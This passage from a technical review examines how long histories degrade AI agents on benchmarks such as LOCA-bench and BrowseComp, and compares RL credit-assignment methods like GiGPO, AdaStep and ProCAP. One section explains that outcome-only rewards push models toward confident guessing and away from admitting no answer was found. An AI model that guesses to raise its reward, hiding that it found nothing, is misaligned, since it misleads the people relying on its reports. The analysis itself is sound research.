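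The amount of work is a more serious confound. A larger environment has more exams to copy and more products to check, and one slip fails the run. If Claude handled each 8,000 tokens of environment correctly 96% of the time, however long its history was, it would succeed in 52% of the 128,000-token environments. Extra work alone could therefore account for about 70% of the measured fall. The 96% comes from only three failures, and with five, the same calculation gives 33%, almost exactly the measured score. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, since 72% per 8,000 tokens would leave it with less than 1% at 128,000. Its failures in small environments were probably concentrated in a few tasks that it found hard at any size. LOCA-bench shows that agents do much worse in larger environments, but it can't separate the effect of a long history from the effect of a larger job.

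Agents also fail by not reading enough of their environment. Once environments exceeded 96,000 tokens, most models' runs grew little longer and their number of tool calls levelled off. In environments of 128,000 tokens, Gemini's average run was only 101,000 tokens long, including its own output, so in many runs it probably never saw some of the information it needed. In one transcript, an agent searching a shop of more than 200 products fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. This differs from misreading a history because the missing facts were never in it.

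In other transcripts, agents made errors about text they had seen or could easily have checked. One agent left exam dates from emails out of its schedule. Another was told to keep a file's column names but wrote its results under different ones without opening the file. A third correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

### Managing the history in LOCA-bench

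Zeng and colleagues also tested ways of managing the history, all in the 128,000-token environments.

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Deleting old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Telling the model how much context is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
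| Letting the model keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Letting the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each score comes from 75 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The test of the three deletion and compaction methods was also limited for Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the methods started only at 200,000 tokens and, without them, both models' runs averaged fewer tokens than that.

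Calling tools from code was the only method that clearly helped all three models. The model writes a short program that, for example, checks every page of a shop's catalogue and returns only the products that are low in stock. This keeps the full catalogue out of the history and moves repetitive work from the model to ordinary software, so the gain doesn't come only from a shorter input. Calling tools from code raised Claude's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature. Running Claude inside Anthropic's ready-made agent framework lowered its score to 26.7%. The model launched sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in a history full of their failed attempts.

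### Giving up during long searches

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how agents end a long search. They ran four open models on three sets of questions that require many searches. Two of the sets, BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, use the live web, and the third, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed collection of documents. Each run could last up to 100 turns, and they repeated most experiments five times. Another model classified each ending by whether the agent gave up, answered while admitting unresolved doubts, answered confidently, or ran out of turns or context. Its labels matched human labels in 98.7% of 300 runs.

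The table shows how runs ended on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Wrong and confident | Wrong and uncertain | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |

None of these runs reached a limit. GLM-4.7 stopped after an average of 27.5 turns and 67,000 tokens, about a third of its window. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs. As runs grew longer, accuracy dropped sharply, and the most common outcomes became giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. *Lost in the Maze* also found that popular search agents fill their histories with noisy material and sometimes stop early.

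Agents finish easy questions sooner, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that length does harm. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Xia and colleagues grouped questions by how often the model solved them in five attempts. Even on questions it solved at least 80% of the time, the model gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer in many of the failed runs. This shows that models do abandon questions they can answer, but an unlucky first search could make such a run both long and unsuccessful.

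They also had a model label a step "struggle" if the agent's reasoning showed repeated failure or no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggle were more likely to end in one of these two ways. Longer runs were also generally more likely to do so when the amount of struggle was similar. The evidence about struggle is weaker than it seems, because the label covers statements such as "still cannot", which are close to the definition of giving up.

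### Removing parts of the history

A pruning experiment gives better evidence because the questions stay the same while the history changes. At every step, Xia and colleagues kept the latest three turns and deleted the older tool results, the older reasoning, or everything older.

Removing older tool results from Qwen3.5's history on BrowseComp cut the average history from 57,800 tokens to 20,700 and lengthened the average run from 22 turns to 41. When its older reasoning was removed, the model lost track of its progress and searched more, so the history grew to 71,700 tokens. Both changes reduced the overall share of runs that ended with the model giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. Deleting everything older than three turns nearly eliminated these endings, but many more runs used up all their turns without an answer.

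The second of these results is the most informative, because the model became less likely to stop in these ways even though its history was longer. The content of the history must have mattered, and the agent's own accounts of failed searches are the obvious candidate. That would fit the earlier experiments, in which failed attempts did more harm than neutral text of the same length. *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents* (2026) also reports interference in search agents, but traces it mainly to the most recently retrieved documents, which the pruning left in place.

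The pruning shows that the history leads models to stop, but not that stopping is a mistake. After forty failed searches, giving up may be reasonable. An agent given only its last three turns has no record of how long it has been failing, so it has less reason to stop.

### Seven ways to manage a search

The next experiment, which compared seven ways of managing the history, shows more clearly whether the extra searching helps. Three replace the history with a summary, one when it reaches 32,000 tokens (96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus), one every ten turns, and one when there are signs that the agent is stuck. Another three delete old tool results, and one of these also adds summaries. The last is FoldAgent, the method from Sun and colleagues' paper on context-folding, in which the main agent hands parts of the task to sub-agents and receives only short reports. The first four columns give Qwen3.5's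 results on BrowseComp, and the last two give average accuracy over all three benchmarks.

| Method | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and uncertain | No answer | Tool calls | Average, Qwen3.5 | Average, GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summary by length | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Summary by turns | 46.6 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
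| Summary when stuck | 45.8 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 53.4 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Delete all but the last tool result | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep tool results from the last 3 turns | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| The same, plus summaries | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Every method raised the average for both models, mostly by making the agent search for longer. The full-history agent also had unused turns in which it could have kept searching, but prompting it to continue after it gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer had almost no effect. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the combined rate of these two outcomes went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

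These numbers also suggest that hard questions explain much, but not all, of the failure in long runs. With summaries triggered by length, the share of Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs that ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer fell by 51 points, while correct answers rose by about 12 points and unfinished runs by 38. With FoldAgent, that share fell by 47 points and correct answers rose by 19. So perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the stops were premature, meaning that more searching with a managed history would have found the answer within 100 turns. In most of the other cases, the agent kept searching until it ran out of turns.

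The best method depends on the model. FoldAgent was the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5, and it raised GLM-5.0 from 44.6% to 60.0% on BrowseComp. For GLM-4.7 it had the lowest average, perhaps because delegating work well is difficult. The other methods' results for GLM-4.7 are too close to rank, since individual benchmark scores varied by one to six points between repetitions.

Running the same question several times is an alternative to managing the history. Xia and colleagues generated eight full-history runs per question, discarded those in which the agent gave up or gave an uncertain answer, and then chose among the rest. Discarding those runs raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on how they chose. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs ended in these ways, repeated full-history runs could match or beat the best runs with managed history.

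### Twenty-six models at two lengths

LOCA-bench and the search study together cover only ten models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested far more models, but on questions about supplied documents rather than agent tasks. The study used 172 billion tokens. A program generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions concerned one document, others required combining several, and others were about people or details that didn't exist, to test whether the model would invent an answer.

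Roig tested 26 open-weight models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. The median drop in score from the shorter length to the longer one was 10.4 points. One very weak model improved slightly, and the others lost between 3.2 points (GLM-4.7) and 28.3 points (Llama 3.3 70B). Models that read about equally well at 32,000 tokens can differ widely at 128,000. GLM-4.7 fell from 86.4% to 83.2%, while Llama 3.1 405B fell from 84.8% to 58.3%.

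Even a test at 128,000 tokens can be too short to reveal a difference between models. Qwen3 Next and GLM-4.6 were within about two points of each other at both lengths, but at 200,000 tokens Qwen3 Next scored 82.7% and GLM-4.6 scored 37.7%. At that length, GLM-4.6 invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that didn't exist.

As inputs grew longer, accuracy fell more on questions that required combining documents than on lookups of single facts. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, one large Qwen coding model fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on multi-document questions. MiniMax's comparison of attention designs showed a similar contrast between lookups and counting. As in LOCA-bench, longer inputs contained more documents, so some multi-document questions probably also required more work. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier,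 so the size of the losses is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Current models

The newest models are much better at finding text in very long inputs. A common test is the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), published in March, reports scores at or near a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. By September, OpenAI had reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing weakness of these models. That seems right for lookups, but the test doesn't require the model to combine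 many facts or keep track of a changing state, tasks on which models have usually lost more accuracy.

Searching has improved as well. OpenAI lists BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly twice what Xia and colleagues' open models achieved with full histories. The tools and settings differ, so better use of the history may explain only part of the gap. Still, the scores show that language-model agents don't inherently give up often on BrowseComp.

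How the history is handled still matters for these models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Willison. OpenAI's version keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. It also cost less to run, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. The 37-point difference between two setups of one model is larger than most differences between competing models, so comparisons of agents are of little use unless their histories are handled in similar ways.

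Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), an independent test, found that GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and scored two points higher. A model that uses fewer tokens avoids some of the problems of long histories, even if it is no better at handling them.

For the models released in November, the published comparisons measure general ability and long professional tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier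 Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3% on this test in September, so long professional tasks are much further from solved than lookups. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This shows that current models can sustain useful work for more than a day, but not how accurately they read any one long history.

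### What the differences mean for training

These differences affect how much a developer can learn from each rollout. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 had nearly the same success rate in LOCA-bench's smallest environments. The table uses their scores and the earlier formula to estimate the share of groups of eight rollouts that would be mixed, meaning they contain at least one success and one failure. The estimate treats all tasks as equally hard, so the real shares would be lower.

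| Environment size | Success, GPT-5.2 | Mixed groups, GPT-5.2 | Success, Kimi K2 | Mixed groups, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 72.0% | 93% | 74.7% | 90% |
| 64K | 52.0% | 99% | 25.3% | 90% |
| 128K | 38.7% | 98% | 8.0% | 49% |
| 256K | 21.3% | 85% | 2.7% | 20% |

At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 already succeeds twice as often as Kimi K2, but the outcome still separates good rollouts from bad ones in at least nine out of ten groups for both models. The gap becomes a training problem at 128,000 tokens, where half of Kimi K2's groups would provide no outcome signal. In about three-quarters of its remaining groups, exactly one rollout would succeed, compared with a tenth for GPT-5.2. Kimi K2's updates would therefore depend heavily on single episodes, a problem that developers could not detect by testing on short tasks.

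Managing the history can produce more successes, but each one takes more tool calls. Qwen3.5 made about 62 tool calls per correct BrowseComp answer with its full history, about 106 with FoldAgent, and about 124 with summaries triggered by length. The increase was largely due to the many runs that searched to the turn limit and failed. The extra calls may be worthwhile if they produce successes on questions where every full-history rollout fails.

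How a model fails also affects what it learns. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives the same score to giving up and guessing wrongly, so a model can only gain by guessing. In Xia and colleagues' runs, between 4% and 17% of uncertain answers were correct on BrowseComp, and between 51% and 88% on BrowseComp-Plus, depending on the model. Outcome training would therefore push a model that tends to give up, such as GLM-4.7, towards guessing. That would raise its score without improving its search or reading, and make it less likely to report that it had found no answer. A small penalty for wrong answers would weaken this incentive but also discourage uncertain answers that turn out to be right.

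Long histories also appeared less often in the successful search runs than in the failed ones, because most correct answers came early. Actions taken after a long history therefore came mainly from failed runs, so GRPO would mostly discourage them, even the sensible ones. A model that already reads long histories well would take more late actions that lead to success, which training could then reinforce.

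## Training experiments that keep the full history

The estimates so far assume a fixed success rate. During training, each update changes both the success rate and the agent's history, because the model writes part of that history. Experiments that follow agents through training show further problems, some of which appear well before the histories become long.

### The echo trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on three simple games and a shopping site, with at most five turns per episode. In most of the game runs, reward rose at first and later collapsed. The models' written reasoning varied between rollouts early in training but later settled into a few fixed phrases, a pattern *RAGEN* calls an echo trap. The model trains on its own outputs, so a phrase that happens to precede a reward becomes more common in the next batch, and the alternatives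 gradually disappear.

The spread of rewards often shrank before performance fell. In one run on the game Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Runs rarely recovered after the size of the gradient suddenly jumped. Training only on the tasks whose rollouts varied most in reward helped, which fits the earlier analysis of mixed groups. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it.

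The models also reasoned less as training went on. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average length of their reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some rollouts earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there. Outcome training can therefore reinforce a misreading that happens to lead to success.

Long histories can't be the cause of the echo trap, because one of the games that collapsed has only one turn. The experiments show that outcome training alone can narrow a small model's behaviour. In a long episode, that narrowing can affect more decisions.

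### Training with up to 75 tool turns

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on much longer episodes. The agent answers research questions about text and images by searching the web, reading pages and inspecting pictures. Each episode can use up to 128,000 tokens of context and 75 tool turns. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model fine-tuned on about 27,000 demonstrations. The model generated 16 rollouts per question, and another model judged the final answers. Every action in a rollout received the same advantage, which was the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other 15.

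With an ordinary training setup at this length, reward rose very slowly at first. According to Tai and colleagues, a weak agent often lost the right direction early and kept searching, so its rollouts ended in long runs of poor actions. These actions used computing time and added little to the training signal. Generating a batch of 512 rollouts took an average of 14.8 minutes with a 25-turn limit, and 25.3 minutes after the team raised the limit.

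Later in training, entropy collapsed, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer possible outputs. The agent repeated a narrow set of searches, and reward stopped improving. Tai and colleagues argue that this collapse does more harm in long episodes, because an early choice of which person or source to investigate determines what the agent can find afterwards.

They raised the turn limit from 25 to 50 after step 5 and to 75 after step 15. During the first five steps, a stronger model also scored each token the agent wrote, which assigned credit much more finely than the final reward did. When entropy collapsed, they went back to the checkpoint from step 20 and continued with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The main run ended at step 25.

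A separate run allowed 75 turns from the start. Its early validation scores were close to those of a run limited to 25 turns, and then they declined. The 25-turn run also declined, so this comparison is weak evidence for raising the limit gradually. Both comparison runs kept the stronger model's scoring on for longer than the main run did, which could have caused both declines. A cleaner test would use the same scoring schedule and change only the turn limit. There is better evidence that starting with a lower limit saves compute, since the 25-turn limit gave about the same early validation score with shorter rollouts.

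The evidence for the rescue from entropy collapse has similar gaps. Tai and colleagues changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, and the resumed run also drew new random rollouts. The agent's final score on a visual browsing benchmark was 42.3% with 75 turns allowed and 35.7% with 50. If they tested the earlier checkpoints with fewer turns, the extra turns explain part of the final rise.

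Most rollouts also stayed well below the 75-turn limit. Rollouts averaged 14.3 tool calls over the first five training steps and 21.7 over the last five. Throughout training, incorrect rollouts used more tool calls on average than correct ones. A shared advantage would therefore mostly discourage late actions, as in Xia and colleagues' search experiments.

### What training improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether outcome training makes individual actions better. They collected equal numbers of intermediate states from episodes by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after GRPO training. They then gave both versions the same state and history, sampled 16 actions from each version, and compared the average quality of the actions.

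They chose two tasks in which software can score a single action. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a complete program at each turn and sees which tests fail, and the score is the share of tests the program passes. In this version of FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with known rules, and the score is the exact value of a move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

For a second comparison, they inserted an error just before the state. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

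| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after an injected error where they were better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Episodes completed after an injected error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Episodes completed after an injected error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The two models could also tie, so the first row doesn't mean that the original model was better everywhere else. But the trained model's average action quality was slightly lower. It still solved more tasks, even when both models had many attempts at each one. Its advantage was in recovering from errors and in the later part of episodes.

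Zhu and colleagues saw the same divergence develop during training. On DeepCoder-MT, episode reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual actions, measured on a fixed set of 512 states, fell by 0.097.

The shared advantage may explain this. If an agent writes a poor program and then repairs it, GRPO reinforces both actions equally. An agent that writes the program correctly on the first attempt earns the same reward. When plenty of turns remain, training on the outcome therefore reinforces repair but only weakly discourages the initial mistake.

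But lower action scores don't prove that training credited the wrong actions. Submitting a rough program early to see which tests fail can help the agent finish, even though the program scores badly. The FrozenLake scores assume perfect play afterwards, so they may undervalue a cautious move by an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy, BudgetMix, is a more direct test of this explanation. It sets a random turn limit for each group of rollouts, between 10% and 100% of the maximum, and leaves the reward unchanged. As in their ordinary training, the prompt includes the limit and the number of turns left. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts.

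| Training | FrozenLake, quarter of the turns | FrozenLake, all turns | DeepCoder-MT, quarter of the turns | DeepCoder-MT, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO | 28.7 | 72.4 | 29.2 | 59.0 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 37.6 | 73.5 | 38.1 | 61.2 |

Training with ordinary GRPO made the model worse when turns were scarce. Training with BudgetMix improved it at both turn limits, and the quality of single actions no longer fell. The two methods differed only in their turn limits, so at least part of the decline under ordinary GRPO came from always training with a generous limit.

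The recovery results may also reflect how the models use their history. In FrozenLake, the best move depends only on the agent's position and the turns left, so a model that ignored irrelevant history would choose equally well with or without a mistake in it. Training may have made the model less likely to follow one bad move with another, which would fit Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning reduces self-conditioning. But a random bad move also takes the agent to unusual positions, and the trained model may just play better from those. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing both models the same positions with and without the mistake in the history.

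### Credit for repeated states

A more direct remedy is to estimate the value of each action separately. A critic can do this but is hard to train on long tasks. GiGPO, a 2025 method, instead looks for moments when several rollouts of one task reached the same state and did different things. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, describe how it works. Suppose rollout $i$ ends after $T_i$ turns with reward $R_i$. The return from turn $t$ is the reward discounted by the number of turns still to come:

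$$R_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

The software collects all the steps that share a state into a group $\mathcal{G}$ and compares their returns:

$$A^{\text{step}}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \text{mean}(\mathcal{G})}{\text{std}(\mathcal{G})}$$

It then adds this local advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode, $A_i$, with a fixed weight $\omega$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

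If agents that opened the fridge in a certain kitchen usually succeeded and those that opened a drawer usually failed, opening the fridge gets extra credit even in a failed episode. The comparison needs no critic or additional rollouts.

The weakness is that each return also depends on everything the agent did afterwards. In one of *AdaStep*'s examples, two shopping agents on the same product page both clicked the correct flavour. One completed the purchase in 8 steps, while the other went back, browsed more pages and finished in 23. GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the short episode and −1.51 in the long one.

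AdaStep reduces the weight of the local advantage when it is unreliable. It looks for the multiplier $w$ that brings the estimated advantage as close as possible, in mean squared error, to the true one. The total variance of the returns in a state has two parts. One comes from differences between the average returns of the actions, and the other from the scatter among returns that followed the same action. The best multiplier is the first part's share of the total:

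$$w = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s, a)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)}$$

Suppose four rollouts visit a state. One succeeds 10 turns later and another 20 turns later, which gives returns of about 0.60 and 0.36 with $\gamma = 0.95$. The other two fail. The table shows two ways the agents' actions, A and B, could be paired with these returns.

| Return | Action, first case | Action, second case |
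|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | A | A |
| 0.36 | A | B |
| 0 | B | A |
| 0 | B | B |
| **Weight $w$** | **0.89** | **0.06** |

When both successes follow A, the choice of action explains most of the variation, and the local advantage keeps 89% of its size. When each action leads to one success and one failure, it keeps only 6%. In the shopping example, the two clicks end up with advantages of 1.07 and 0.35.

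The formula needs at least two different actions in the state and at least two returns for each action. Otherwise, AdaStep uses a weight of 1, as GiGPO does in its usual settings. For an agent with many possible actions, much of the training may therefore still use the uncorrected estimate.

These are the success rates in the *AdaStep* experiments for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a text game about simple science experiments.

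| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 70.4 | 43.0 |
| GiGPO | 88.0 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| HGPO | 91.9 | 76.4 | 47.6 |
| AdaStep | 93.0 | 80.3 | 48.7 |

Most of the gain over GRPO comes from GiGPO's comparison of repeated states, and the reweighting adds another 2 to 5 points. Credit for the whole episode is still useful. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an ALFWorld experiment in which a model trained with only episode credit succeeded 85.9% of the time, one with only step credit 84.6%, and one with an equal mixture of the two 93.1%.

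### One state, two histories

GiGPO treats two visits to a state as comparable if the agent saw the same observation. But an agent that rereads its history receives a different input each time. One agent may arrive in the kitchen having already found the mug it needs, and another after ten failed commands, so their chances of success differ before either acts there.

Write $V(h)$ for the expected return after history $h$, $Q(h,a)$ for the expected return if the agent then takes action $a$, and $\bar{V}$ for the average of $V(h)$ over the histories in the group. Before division by the standard deviation, the step advantage for rollout $i$ is approximately

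$$R_i - \bar{V} = \left[Q(h_i,a_i) - V(h_i)\right] + \left[V(h_i) - \bar{V}\right] + \left[R_i - Q(h_i,a_i)\right]$$

Credit assignment should measure the first bracket. The middle bracket rewards or penalises the action for the history that preceded it, and the last is luck in the rest of the episode.

The middle term doesn't depend on the action, so it adds only noise to the update, as the routine turns do in Pernot and Retault's analysis. This noise grows as the histories in a group differ more in how much they help or mislead the model. Imperfect reading adds to the noise, because two histories with the same facts can lead to different results if the model overlooks a fact in one of them.

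Different histories also break AdaStep's assumption that the returns in a group are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose, in the first case of the worked example, both agents that chose A had already found the mug and the other two hadn't. Having the mug already could then explain all the difference in returns, but the weight would still be 0.89.

One fix is to group only steps with identical histories, but for an agent that sees its full history, such groups would be almost useless after the first few turns, because two sampled rollouts rarely stay word for word the same. HGPO, a method from 2026, instead forms groups at several depths of shared history. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* quotes results for HGPO and GiGPO in the same software, with both agents shown a window of four steps. On ALFWorld, HGPO was 1.6 points better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.3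 points better with a 7-billion one. On WebShop, it was 4.9 and 1.5 points better, respectively. The *AdaStep* experiments also found HGPO ahead on ALFWorld, but on WebShop it was 21 points behind GiGPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2 points behind with a 4-billion one. So it is unclear how much matching histories helps.

Short windows also make the difficulty look smaller than it is. In the *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* experiments, the smaller ALFWorld agent saw only a two-step history, so two visits to the same state can have nearly the same input. This would almost never happen after 100 turns of a coding task when the agent keeps the full history.

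State grouping has had mixed results on tasks where agents search the web or write code. The table compares it with GRPO. The search results come from *Self-Credit* and are for GiGPO. The AppWorld results come from Zhong and colleagues and are for G2PO, a related method that estimates the value of each state from the outcomes of the rollouts that passed through it.

| Task | Model | GRPO | State grouping |
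|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 26.1 |
| GAIA | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Gemma4-E4B | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 61.7 | 56.9 |

States recur less often in these environments, so there is less to compare. Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast in their matched-state tests. GiGPO improved single actions in FrozenLake, where agents often return to the same square, but not in DeepCoder-MT, where they rarely submit the same program twice.

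Discounting may be another cause. GiGPO gives a step more credit the sooner success follows, which could teach an agent to stop searching early. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 6.7 turns after training with GiGPO and 10.8 after training with GRPO. The GiGPO version never opened a document marked as relevant to the answer. The comparisons don't separate the effect of discounting from that of mixed histories.

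### Judging how a turn uses the history

ProCAP, the method from Zhong and colleagues' playlist example, doesn't need states to repeat. A separate model reads each turn and assigns three labels. Progress is worth $p = +0.5$ if the turn achieved something lasting and $-0.6$ if it undid earlier work. Adaptation is worth $a = +0.3$ if the turn correctly used facts the agent had already seen, and $-0.6$ if it relied on something those facts contradict. Both can also be zero. The software combines the strongest positive and the strongest negative value:

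$$u = \max(p, a, 0) + \min(p, a, 0)$$

The third label, compliance, sets an upper limit on a turn's credit. If a turn breaks a core requirement of the task, the software sets its credit to −0.9, whatever else the turn achieved. The software also limits the credit of turns whose commands fail. It then subtracts the group's average credit from each turn's credit and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

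In the playlist example, the turn that deleted the song from only one of the two playlists gets 0.5 for progress and −0.6 for adaptation, so its credit is −0.1. The earlier call that correctly listed both playlists can get positive credit even if the episode fails. Credits can also differ within a group whose rollouts all failed.

The table shows AppWorld results in percent. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes every task in it. TRIAGE is a rival method that uses the same judge model but gives each turn a single label.

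| Method | Tasks, 4B model | Scenarios, 4B model | Tasks, 9B model | Scenarios, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.4 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 42.6 |
| TRIAGE | 48.2 | 28.7 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| ProCAP | 51.5 | 37.9 | 73.5 | 59.0 |

For the larger model, TRIAGE achieved about three-quarters of ProCAP's gain over GRPO, so most of the benefit came from having a capable judge rather than from the separate labels. The smaller model's task score improved modestly. When only the information shown to the judge was changed, that score ranged from 49.7% to 54.5%.

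Of these methods, the adaptation label is the closest to a reward for reading the history correctly. But the comparison changes all three labels at once, so it doesn't show how much this one contributed. The judge also sees at most five earlier turns, so it would miss a contradiction of something the agent read fifty turns ago, an error that long histories make more likely. When the judge saw ten earlier turns instead of five, its agreement with reference labels from another AI model fell from 74.2% to 70.8%.

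### Rewarding evidence and varying the history

Another way to train reading is to give credit for finding the right evidence as well as the right answer. *Self-Credit* asks the agent itself to cite the earlier turns that contained critical evidence, and multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

$$A_{i,t} = w_{i,t} A_i$$

In a successful rollout, a cited turn normally gets a weight above 1. The weight is larger if at least two successful rollouts cite a similar turn and no failed rollout does. If both successful and failed rollouts cite a similar turn, the weight is 1. Turns that only failed rollouts cite can receive a larger penalty. Comparing rollouts stops the agent from gaining extra credit by citing everything.

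On BrowseComp-Plus, models with 32 and 8 billion parameters scored 47.0% and 40.6%. When the researchers replaced the agent's citations with random ones, the scores fell to 38.6% and 32.5%. The drops suggest that it matters which turns get credit, but the test had only 83 questions, so each drop amounts to about seven questions. The method also trains agents on summaries, so these results don't show whether citations would work as well with the full history.

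In a cited turn, the agent has usually found something, such as the right document in a search, and the weight reinforces that search. It doesn't directly reinforce a later turn that uses the document correctly after thousands of tokens of other text. Tang and colleagues' belief rewards come closer, but they test predictions about the next observation. A reward for long-range reading would have to check whether the agent's current action agrees with a specific fact from far back in its history. In environments like AppWorld, software could do some of this checking, because the tool results already contain the facts.

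To test whether a long history itself slows learning, researchers need to change what the agent sees without changing the task. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 179 visual puzzles and games built for such experiments. Its software can add captions to the agent's input, remove the game's rules from it or limit the number of past turns it includes, while the game itself stays the same.

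In their training experiments, adding captions to the images improved learning in every environment they tested, and removing the rules sometimes prevented learning altogether. The choice among three training algorithms had less effect. Captions and rules make the current situation easier to understand, so these results are more about the quality of the input than its length. But they support the general point that a model can't learn much from rewards if it misunderstands its input.

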